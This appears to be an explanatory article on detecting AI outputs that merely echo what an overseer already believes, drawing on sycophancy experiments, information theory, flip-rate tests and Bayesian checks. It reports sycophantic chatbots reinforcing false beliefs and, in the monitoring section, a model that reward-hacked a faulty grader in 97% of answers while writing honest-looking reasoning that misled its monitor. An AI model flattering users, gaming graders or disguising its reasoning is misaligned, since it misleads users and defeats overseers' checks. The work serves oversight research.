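# Detecting AI outputs that merely echo what the overseer already knows

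## What an echo is and why it misleads

An engineer asks an AI system to review the code of a web service that has started showing customers outdated prices. She mentions that she suspects the cache, which stores recent results so the service doesn't have to fetch them again. The system writes a two-page review concluding that the cache is at fault. That may well be right, but a system that had never read the code could have written the same review from her request and what any engineer knows about caches. If that is what happened, she knows no more about the fault than she did before, although she probably feels surer that the cache is the cause.

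People who supervise AI systems increasingly depend on text that the systems write, such as code reviews and research reports. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and supervisors read that too. Some supervisors are AI judges, language models that grade or compare other models' outputs.

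The overseer is the person, team or AI system that receives an AI's output and must decide what to believe or do because of it, such as the engineer in the example. The overseer's baseline is everything it has before reading the output: the inputs it supplied, its prior beliefs, and earlier outputs it has seen. An echo is an output that someone could have produced from this baseline alone, so it adds no information about the question asked. Conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much information an output adds to the baseline. Whether an output is an echo depends on the reader and the question. A colleague who had never thought of the cache would learn something from the review, and the engineer might learn from it how to clear a cache safely.

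An echo doesn't have to repeat the overseer word for word. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations in which users developed delusional beliefs, 36.3% of all chatbot messages contained a reflective summary. The chatbots commonly rephrased something the user had said, extended it and told the user how significant it was.

The baseline should include the model's earlier outputs because models build on what they have already written. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In their statistical model of how each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. The sample is small and came largely from a support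 group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and the method shows only that earlier messages predict later ones. Even so, an engineer who gets the same diagnosis twice in one conversation has little reason to treat the second as additional evidence.

### What an echo is not

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants by more than the evidence warrants. It is one cause of echoes, but a model can also echo the request because it failed to understand the code. A sycophantic answer can still contain information the user didn't have. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) defines a report as sycophantic when it is closer to the user's prior belief than the model's own best estimate is. Suppose the user expects 10, the model's evidence points to 20, and the model reports 14. A reader who knows how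 far the model shifts its answers towards the user's belief can work out that its estimate was 20.

The same paper gives a reason for sycophancy that does not depend on rewarding agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi's mathematical model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable in the user's field as it is in the fields the company advertises, and each check against the truth tends to expose a weaker model. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, because bold answers look well informed. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, it does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe. An overseer who reads closely only when a report surprises her may create the same incentive.

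An echo need not be false. The cache may really be at fault, but the review would have read the same had the engineer been wrong. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five code-writing models 538 faulty Python programs, once with a correct diagnosis and once with a confident wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 175 programs only when given the correct diagnosis and 13 only when given the wrong one. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 68 and 9. When the researchers asked separately whether the wrong diagnosis pointed at the real fault, the models mostly answered that it did not.

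This is a harsher test than the engineer's passing remark, because the wrong diagnosis was phrased as an assertive instruction about what to change. Part of the gap also arises because a correct diagnosis helps. However, the three open-weight models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Falsehoods that aren't echoes are also familiar. For example, a model may invent a configuration setting that the engineer has never heard of.

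Plagiarism means copying from third parties without credit, and the overseer may never have seen the original. If the review copies its diagnosis from a forum post the engineer has not read, the post's author can object, but the engineer has still learned something.

An echo is hardest to distinguish from independent agreement, because the wording can be identical. Suppose the engineer thinks it 60% likely that the cache is at fault. A reviewer who has studied the code blames the cache in 80% of cases where it is at fault and 20% of cases where it is not. When this reviewer blames the cache, the engineer's odds should rise fourfold, from 1.5:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of about 86%. A second reviewer, who names whatever the engineer suspects, would have blamed the cache either way, so the engineer's belief should stay at 60%. If she mistakes the second reviewer for the first, she moves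 to 86% without any new evidence.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on the same wire-service report would give him slightly more evidence, but less than two separate investigations would. Most AI advice probably falls in between, because the system and the overseer share part of their evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define information overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human knows. They model a human who treats the advice as independent and so counts the shared part twice. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes this person's decisions worse than having no AI would, even though its advice contains some new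 information. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds that the loss grows with the person's trust in the AI, so some undue distrust protects her when the advice is weak and redundant. These results come from models of people and don't show how often real overseers fall into the harmful range.

### Growing surer without learning anything

Echoes can mislead even a careful reader. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a reasoner who updates her beliefs perfectly but misjudges where her evidence comes from. She has seen some data and believes several hypotheses to different degrees. She tells a chatbot one of them, chosen with probability equal to her degree of belief in it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her choice and show her examples from the world, and with enough of these she would settle on the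 hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead shows her examples that the hypothesis she stated would generate, and she treats them as if they came from the world.

Averaged over all the hypotheses she might have named, those examples come in the mixture she already expected, so on average they leave her beliefs where they were. But each person keeps receiving examples that fit the one hypothesis she named. If a hundred engineers each think the cache is 60% likely and the database 40% likely, sixty will name the cache and become nearly certain of it, and forty will do the same with the database. The average belief in the cache is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing, even though every engineer in it is now nearly certain.

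Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 online participants with a version of the 2-4-6 task, a rule-guessing game from 1960s psychology. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then showed them new sequences one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A natural guess, such as "increases by 2", is too narrow.

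The chatbot had five versions with different instructions. One was instructed to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12, and another to pick sequences that obeyed the rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. The random version showed even numbers from a list fixed in advance, regardless of the guess. The "agreeable" version was instructed to flatter, and the default version was instructed only to run the game.

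Of the participants who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who used the disconfirming chatbot, 11.8% with the agreeable one, 8.4% with the confirming one and 5.9% with the default one. Between the first round and the last, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one, but fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. So the group that found the rule most often also lost the most confidence. Instructing the chatbot to flatter did not push discovery below the default level, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone.

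The game was short, with a median of 5.4 minutes for the whole study, and participants had little at stake. The confidence figures are less certain because 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. The gap in discovery is more robust. Even if all 53 people who gave no final guess had been in the random group and would have failed, that group's discovery rate would still be roughly 15%, assuming groups of about equal size.

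Several other comparisons are weak. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, and the default chatbot's rate was significantly lower than the disconfirming chatbot's only in a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent in discovery, but their equivalence margin of 11.9 percentage points is larger than either group's discovery rate.

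In a smaller experiment closer to the engineer's situation, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) had 24 students debug two machine-learning programs. The students used a chatbot designed to validate their mistaken suspicions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. They achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and about 5% with the validating one, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. Afterwards, 71% reported no difference between the two chatbots. The researchers built the chatbots to differ sharply, so the result shows what validation can do to a novice but doesn't show how often ordinary systems behave this way.

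### When the overseer knows about the problem

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a longer exchange. A user starts out undecided between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of them, with probability proportional to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports on one. With some fixed probability it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced and inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief correctly under that assumption.

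The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% confident of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that could report only true evidence raised the rate by less, but it still misled some users because it could choose which truths to mention. Checking each statement in a report for accuracy would therefore not protect an overseer.

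Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot worked, except for how often it was sycophantic, which she had to infer. False certainty became much rarer. Its rate began to decline once 60% or more of replies were sycophantic, since the user quickly noticed the pattern and stopped listening. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot that selected from true evidence misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

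The remaining risk is small for any one person. If a reasoner's model of the chatbot is right, she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the chatbots she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

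Real people seem to make less use of a warning than the ideal reasoner does. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to take their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably change how right they felt they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The estimates don't rule out a small effect, and a quarrel with a friend involves pride in a way that a caching fault may not.

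Some evidence points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions from a pool of 30 tasks, including investment choices and forecasts, and recorded which way each person leaned before talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of 249 surveyed researchers expected it to drive them further apart. A version told to be more sycophantic also brought people closer together, but by less. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the standard chatbot were more accurate than people who had no chatbot, by 0.12 standard deviations. Although slanted, the advice gave people facts and considerations they had been missing, so on average it did not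 merely echo them.

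## Measuring what an output adds

Slanted advice can still tell people something new, so a measure of echoing has to count what a report adds to what the overseer already knows, whatever its tone. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides such a measure.

Let Y be the question, R the report and K the overseer's baseline. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a settled question has none. The general formula is −Σ p log₂ p, which adds up one term for each possible answer, p being that answer's probability. Someone who thinks one of two answers 80% likely has 0.72 bits of uncertainty left. Write H(Y | K) for the average uncertainty of an overseer who knows K, and H(Y | K, R) for what remains after she has also read R. Conditional mutual information is the difference:

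I(Y; R | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, R)

For an echo the difference is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose Y is a yes/no question, such as whether the cache is at fault, and both answers are initially equally likely. The engineer's baseline is a hunch that is right 80% of the time. The hunch lowers her uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, so it carries 0.28 bits.

A report that copies the engineer's hunch is also right 80% of the time, but the engineer learns nothing from it because they already know the hunch. A reader who didn't know the hunch would gain 0.28 bits.

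Now suppose a report is right 80% of the time but its errors are unrelated to hers. It agrees with her hunch in 68% of cases, with both right in 64% and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, so her confidence rises from 80% to 94% and 0.32 bits of uncertainty remain. In the other 32% of cases they disagree, which leaves her at even odds, with a full bit of uncertainty. Her average uncertainty is 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1, or about 0.54 bits, so the report has added 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18 bits.

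Real systems may both copy and investigate. Suppose a system copies the hunch in half of all cases, investigates independently in the rest, and never reveals which it has done. It is still right 80% of the time, but it adds only about a third as much as the independent report.

| Report | Right | Bits about Y alone | Bits beyond the hunch | Agrees with hunch | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
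| Copies the hunch | 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Copies it half the time | 80% | 0.28 | 0.06 | 84% | 86% |
| Independent | 80% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 68% | 94% |

If an overseer scored each report on its own and then subtracted the score of her hunch, she would get zero in every row and dismiss the independent report as an echo. *Conditional probing* (2021), a paper on what neural networks' internal representations contain, describes a comparison that avoids this. A predictor runs twice with the baseline as input, first with a blank in place of the new material and then with the material included. The comparison measures how much the material improves the prediction, so material that only repeats the baseline scores zero.

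Measuring accuracy can also fail to detect new information. The independent report never improves the engineer's best guess, because when the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right. She is right 80% of the time with or without it. (A report that was right 90% of the time would raise her accuracy to 90%, since she would follow it whenever the two differed.) But she can use the independent report to judge which of her answers to trust. Suppose she acts only when she is at least 90% sure and otherwise asks a colleague. She would always have to ask if she had only her hunch, but with the report she can act in the 68% of cases where the two agree, and she will be right in 94% of those.

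The 0.18 bits is an average. The score for a single report is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio, the probability she gives the true answer after reading divided by the probability she gave it before. A wrong report scores −0.68 bits if her hunch was right and −1.77 bits if her hunch was also wrong, so one in five reports from this useful source scores below zero. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a closely related score can also be negative, which happens whenever a model would have predicted better by ignoring the text. A poor score on one report is therefore weak evidence that the report is an echo.

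### Applying the measure to a model's reasoning

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to monitors, which are AI systems that read a model's chain of thought to detect misconduct. The monitor is the overseer, and its baseline is the prompt X that the model received. Z is the chain of thought, O is the model's final output, and Y is a property of that output, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating.

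A prompt-only monitor guesses Y from X alone. It might know, for example, that the model usually cheats on hard problems. A chain-of-thought monitor sees both X and Z. Anwar and colleagues take the best possible monitor of each kind and define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the chain-of-thought monitor minus that of the prompt-only monitor. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

with information in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Uplift can't be negative because the best monitor can always ignore the reasoning. The upper limit comes from the probabilities that the two monitors give to the possible values of Y. Accuracy improves only if reading Z raises the highest of these probabilities, and that rise can't exceed the total change in all of them. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total change by the amount of information in Z. So reasoning that adds nothing about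 Y beyond the prompt gives no uplift at all.

The bound is also loose. In the worked example, 0.18 bits is 0.13 nats, which would allow an uplift of 50 percentage points, while the true uplift is zero. The bound remains valid when halved, because a rise in one probability always comes with an equal total fall in the others, but 25 points is still far from zero.

The example shows that information about Y doesn't guarantee any uplift. Information about the output guarantees even less. Anwar and colleagues split what the reasoning reveals about the output into two parts:

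I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term measures everything the reasoning reveals about the output apart from Y. A chain of thought could let a monitor predict every variable name in a program without revealing whether the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore call such information necessary but not sufficient.

Real monitors also do worse than the best possible one, and in the framework their errors have two causes. An information gap arises when the monitor can't work out from the reasoning what the model will do, for instance because the model has disguised its plans. Elicitation error arises when the monitor fails to recognise the property even when it knows the output, perhaps because its instructions describe cheating vaguely. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, since it predicts its own outputs correctly, but it can still misjudge them.

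In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. They also rewarded the model when a monitor judged its reasoning honest. By the end, the model exploited the fault in 97% of its answers while writing what looked like real working, and the monitor's verdicts were right only 6% of the time. A prompt-only monitor that always answered "cheating" would have been right 97% of the time. Missing information can't explain that difference, because the monitor would have done far better if it had not accepted the reasoning as honest.

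When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that made the output easier to predict, cheating fell to about 1% and the monitor's accuracy rose to 94%. The same reward worked less well when the task was to translate mathematics into the formal language Lean. The researchers estimated that the rewarded model's reasoning carried about three times as much information about the output as the reasoning of a model trained with a sound grader. But the monitor's accuracy was only 51% for the rewarded model, compared with 79% for the other model, which also cheated less.

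### When the answer already follows from the baseline

The engineer gave the system the code, so the code is part of her baseline. If the code determines which component is at fault, H(Y | K) is zero, and even an excellent review adds no information by this measure. The problem is clearest in mathematics, where theorems follow from axioms, so in Shannon's sense a person who knows the axioms learns nothing from a proof.

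*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several seeming paradoxes of information theory. Processing data by fixed rules can't add Shannon information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and a learning algorithm, without data from human games. Taken literally, the definition would count every correct deduction from the overseer's own inputs as an echo.

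The trouble is that Shannon's definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with one who can use only a specified set of prediction methods, V. The set might contain everything that one type of neural network can compute, or everything that a person can work out in ten minutes. The reader states a probability for each answer and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. H_V(Y | K) is her average penalty when she knows K and uses the best method in V. Usable information is the amount by which reading something lowers the penalty. *Conditional probing* gives the version with a baseline:

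I_V(R → Y | K) = H_V(Y | K) − H_V(Y | K, R)

If V contains every possible method, this measure equals Shannon's. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages already contain information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decode them. But a real analyst can learn almost nothing from them until someone decrypts them, so decryption creates usable information.

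A smaller example is whether 8,633 is a prime number. The answer follows from the number itself, so a report has no Shannon information to add. But a reader with one minute and no calculator may think the odds are even. If the report gives the factorization 8,633 = 89 × 97, she can check it with one multiplication, and her uncertainty falls from one bit to zero. A report containing only the words "not prime" would be worth less to her, depending on how much she trusted its source.

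The drawback of this repair is that the value now depends on V, and the mathematics doesn't determine which V to use. For a hurried overseer, even an obvious inference counts as new information. Anyone measuring echoes must therefore state what the overseer could have worked out herself and with how much effort.

The definition also assumes that she makes the best use of the report that V allows, including ignoring it, which an overseer who counts the same evidence twice fails to do. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples if V is simple enough, whereas Shannon information is notoriously hard to estimate for complex data. (The section on scoring reviews takes up estimation for text.)

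### Simulating the report

In cryptography, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed a similar idea, that a message conveys knowledge if it transmits the result of a computation the receiver could not have performed. The paper gives the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If he can produce the same conversations at his own typewriter that he would have with the officer, he doesn't need to call.

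*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the formal version. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient receiver, an efficient program called a simulator can produce transcripts that no efficient judge can tell from real ones. The simulator gets the public input and an extra string H, which represents what the receiver already knows or the history of earlier exchanges. H corresponds closely to the overseer's baseline. By analogy, a report is an echo if a simulator with only K and the overseer's resources could have produced reports she can't tell from the real ones.

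The analogy needs one change because a zero-knowledge proof, unlike an echo, convinces the receiver that a claim is true, though it reveals nothing else. Its simulator has to work only for true claims, and the simulated transcripts are not evidence for the claim, because the simulator can choose questions to suit its answers. In a real proof, the receiver chooses questions at random and the prover must answer them on the spot. In one protocol from the 1989 paper, a prover with a false claim has at most a one-half chance of passing each round, and so less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty. Because an echo doesn't reveal even whether the claim is true, its simulator must match the real reports in both cases, without being given the answer.

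Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, apply zero knowledge to AI oversight to protect privacy. For example, an employer might want to check an AI system's conclusion that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the employee's medical records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every check that depends on an outside judgement, such as a physician's. However, a method exists, under a standard cryptographic assumption, if the physician digitally signs her answers. They want the overseer to learn only whether the conclusion is correct, whereas a test for echoes looks for outputs from which the overseer learned nothing. Using a simulator to detect echoes is therefore only an analogy, although the shortcut baselines in a later section are a rough practical version of it.

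### Hard cases

A score for how novel or surprising a text is would rank a page of random characters near the top, because the page is unpredictable throughout. Conditional mutual information gives the same page a value of zero, since the measure counts only information about Y. As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, a message of n random bits contains n bits of information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have produced the bits by tossing coins herself. Finzi and colleagues propose separating random content from structure that a reader with limited computing power can learn. Their examples of mostly random content include configuration files full of randomly generated keys. Facts that have no bearing on the question also get a value of zero. They aren't echoes, because the overseer could not have supplied them. A value of zero therefore means that a report didn't help with the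 question, but it doesn't show whether the report was an echo, random or irrelevant.

Reminders are harder to classify. Suppose a colleague told the engineer last year that the cache keeps prices for 24 hours, and she has forgotten. If her baseline includes everything anyone has ever told her, a report that repeats the fact has no Shannon information, but it can still have usable information because she could not have recalled the fact in the time she had. Repeating a guess she has forgotten is more dangerous. If the report repeats a suspicion she voiced last month, and her present hunch grew out of that suspicion, the report adds nothing. But she may mistake it for a second opinion because she no longer recognises the suspicion as her own.

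A summary of a thousand-page log can't contain more Shannon information than the log, but it can still help. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains that processing can make existing information more usable even though it creates none. An engineer with no time to read the log may learn a great deal from the summary, while one who has just studied the log may learn nothing. The summary's value also depends on how the system chose what to include. If it picked out every line about the cache because the engineer had mentioned the cache, the summary could mislead her, as selected truths misled users in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

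Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that data can encode an answer in such a complicated form that total information is high but usable information is low. A correct diagnosis written in notation that the engineer can't follow would be an example.

Correct confirmations look most like echoes. A reviewer might reply only "you're right" or "you're wrong" to the engineer's hunch about the cache. A stranger who doesn't know the hunch learns nothing about the cache from the reply. If the reviewer investigates independently and is right 80% of the time, the engineer still gets the full 0.18 bits, because she can infer which answer the reviewer reached. If the reviewer just repeats her hunch, the stranger learns something about the cache but she doesn't. Telling whether a reviewer investigates or copies takes a long record of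 replies. An independent reviewer as accurate as she is should contradict her in about 32% of cases, and a reviewer who never contradicts her adds nothing.

### What the overseer can tell apart

A report can inform an overseer only if the overseer notices what is in it. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) represents an evaluator by a partition of all possible inputs into groups whose members look identical to that evaluator. The evaluator must therefore reach the same verdict on every member of a group.

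Mahran's worked example has twenty solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. If all twenty are equally likely, the text of a solution contains one bit of information about whether its reasoning is valid, and this judge receives none of it.

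The judge then tests other systems by sending each a solution and accepting any reply that looks the same to the judge as what it sent. One system reads the reasoning and another reads only the answer, but both can reply with a valid solution that ends in the right digit, so the judge can't tell which of them can detect the flaws. Mahran calls this procedure the echo test. It measures how finely a system distinguishes inputs, but it doesn't detect echoes in the sense used here, since a system that copies its input passes.

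Questioning the systems harder would not help this judge. A second judge helps only if it can tell apart some pair of outputs that the existing judge confuses. A judge that read only the reasoning could do this, and the two together could distinguish all twenty solutions. Running the original judge again would add nothing. The theory assumes that a judge either always notices a given difference or never does. Real judges notice some differences only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to them.

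The same limit applies when an overseer compares real reports with simulated ones. Suppose the engineer reads only the conclusion of each review. She couldn't tell a real review that traces the fault through the code from a simulated one that merely names the cache. She would dismiss the careful review as an echo, although the part she skipped contained the evidence she needed.

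## Changing what the overseer says and watching the answer

An echo comes from the overseer's baseline, so changing part of the baseline should change the echo. The engineer can test this in a few minutes by sending the system the same code three times, once with no opinion, once saying that she suspects the cache, and once saying that she suspects the database. A system that relies on the code should give the same diagnosis each time, unless her suspicion is itself good evidence. Researchers measure sycophancy in much the same way.

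### How the test works

The tester first asks the question without stating an opinion and records the answer. She then asks it again in a new conversation, this time stating a belief, and in a third conversation she states the opposite belief. She counts how often the answer followed what she said.

The overseer needs to reverse her stated belief because deference and independent agreement can look the same. If she states opposite beliefs about the same code and the model agrees both times, at least one of its answers is wrong, provided the code has only one fault.

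The usual summary is the flip rate:

F = (answers that switch to the stated belief) / (neutral answers that differed from that belief)

Suppose the engineer has records of 50 old faults, each in either the cache or the database, and runs all three versions on each.

| What the engineer says | Answers "cache" | Answers "database" |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 30 | 20 |
| "I suspect the cache" | 42 | 8 |
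| "I suspect the database" | 21 | 29 |

When she said she suspected the cache, 12 of the 20 database answers switched to the cache, and when she said she suspected the database, 9 of the 30 cache answers switched to the database. The flip rate is (12 + 9) / (20 + 30), or 42%. Some answers also change by chance. If 2 of the 50 change when she repeats the neutral request, her opinion accounts for about 38 of the 42 percentage points.

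The overseer learns much less from a system with a high flip rate. The system in the earlier example copied her hunch half the time, so it added only about a third as much information as an independent reviewer. Its flip rate would be 50%.

Flip rates miss shifts in confidence that are too small to change the answer. A model that goes from 90% to 55% sure of the cache still answers "cache". Researchers therefore often measure the change in log-odds too. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so in this case they fall from 2.2 to 0.2.

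*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) established the design of these tests. Its trivia questions come in four versions: the question alone, the question with a doubt about the correct answer, with a guess at the correct answer, and with a guess at a wrong one. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues reused these questions in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026). In some later variations of the design, the tester waits until the model has answered, then pushes back with "Are you sure?" and a different answer.

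Other tests describe a quarrel twice, once from each side, and check whether the model tells both people they are right. This works even when nobody knows the correct verdict. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, models told both sides they were right in roughly half of paired cases, according to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026). Another variant attributes the same claim to someone other than the user, to check whether the model gives extra weight to the user or is easily swayed by any claim.

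### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad studied this last variant in detail in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For their main experiments, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in the neutral version. They then added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible.

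The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user ("I believe the answer is…"), to an acquaintance with no credentials, or to a more credible source, such as a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool. All of these influenced the models, the acquaintance least and the credible sources by far the most. When the researchers gave the source a track record of 20%, 50% or 90% correct answers, the models followed it more often the better its record was. When the user endorsed one wrong option and a more trustworthy source endorsed another, models that changed their answers chose the source's option more often than the user's.

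The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

A model that ignored the instructions would produce the same result. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues asked the models who would receive the answer, and added a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the reply. The finding makes it less likely that the models flatter a particular reader. But training on human approval could still have taught them to defer no matter who is reading. The engineer can't expect to solve the problem by telling the model that she won't see its answer.

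The most important result for anyone using flip rates is that a low rate alone does not show that a model is the better reviewer. In one comparison, half of the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the added sentence endorsed the correct answer, so following it would help. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

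Much of Opus 5's resistance to the user is therefore resistance to correction from anyone. Both models followed the user about four-fifths as often as they followed the credible source, although the gap in percentage points was larger for Sonnet 5 (20 points) than for Opus 5 (6 points). An engineer who chooses Opus 5 because she wants a reviewer that won't simply adopt her suspicion might find that it also disregards a credible source such as a textbook.

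Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that warned only against deferring to the user. In two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they also adjusted internal signals while the model ran. As a side effect, models that became less willing to follow the user also became less willing to follow credible sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

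One reason may be that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. In each open-weight model, the researchers found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance stayed close to normal, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When they repeated the search using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search on fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the overlap between the two behaviours is only partial.

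They found no consistent evidence that this mechanism also produces excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of the user's moral views. A low flip rate on factual questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will review the engineer's own code frankly.

### Comparing the shift with Bayes' rule

If some movement towards a stated belief is reasonable, a test needs a standard for how much. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use the model's own stated probabilities. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing E:

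P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

They compare this with the probability the model states in three conditions: when the prompt contains no opinion, when a named third party predicts X, and when the user predicts X. They measure sycophancy as the difference in log-odds between the last two, using the third party as a control for whatever evidence an opinion carries.

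In the cache example, suppose a model gives a 50% chance of a caching fault. It estimates that a certain log entry would appear 60% of the time if the cache were at fault and 20% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, seeing the entry should raise its estimate to 75%. Its actual estimate is 65% when nobody offers an opinion, 68% when a colleague suspects the cache and 75% when the engineer does. The colleague's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.13, and the engineer's raises them by 0.34 more than that, so the model is sycophantic. Its final answer still matches the 75% implied by its own probabilities, because the sycophantic shift offsets its underreaction to the log entry.

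Atwell and colleagues found both patterns in real models. They tested six, most of them small, on forecasting how conversations would end, judging the morality of actions and judging what different cultures find acceptable. The user's opinion had a significant extra effect in all six. When the models gave a single direct estimate, the effect ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Starting from even odds, the smaller effect would move a model to about 52% and the larger to about 76%.

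GPT-4o-mini's total shift was 0.40, but 0.32 of this appeared even when a third party held the opinion. A before-and-after test without this control would have counted the full 0.40 as deference to the user.

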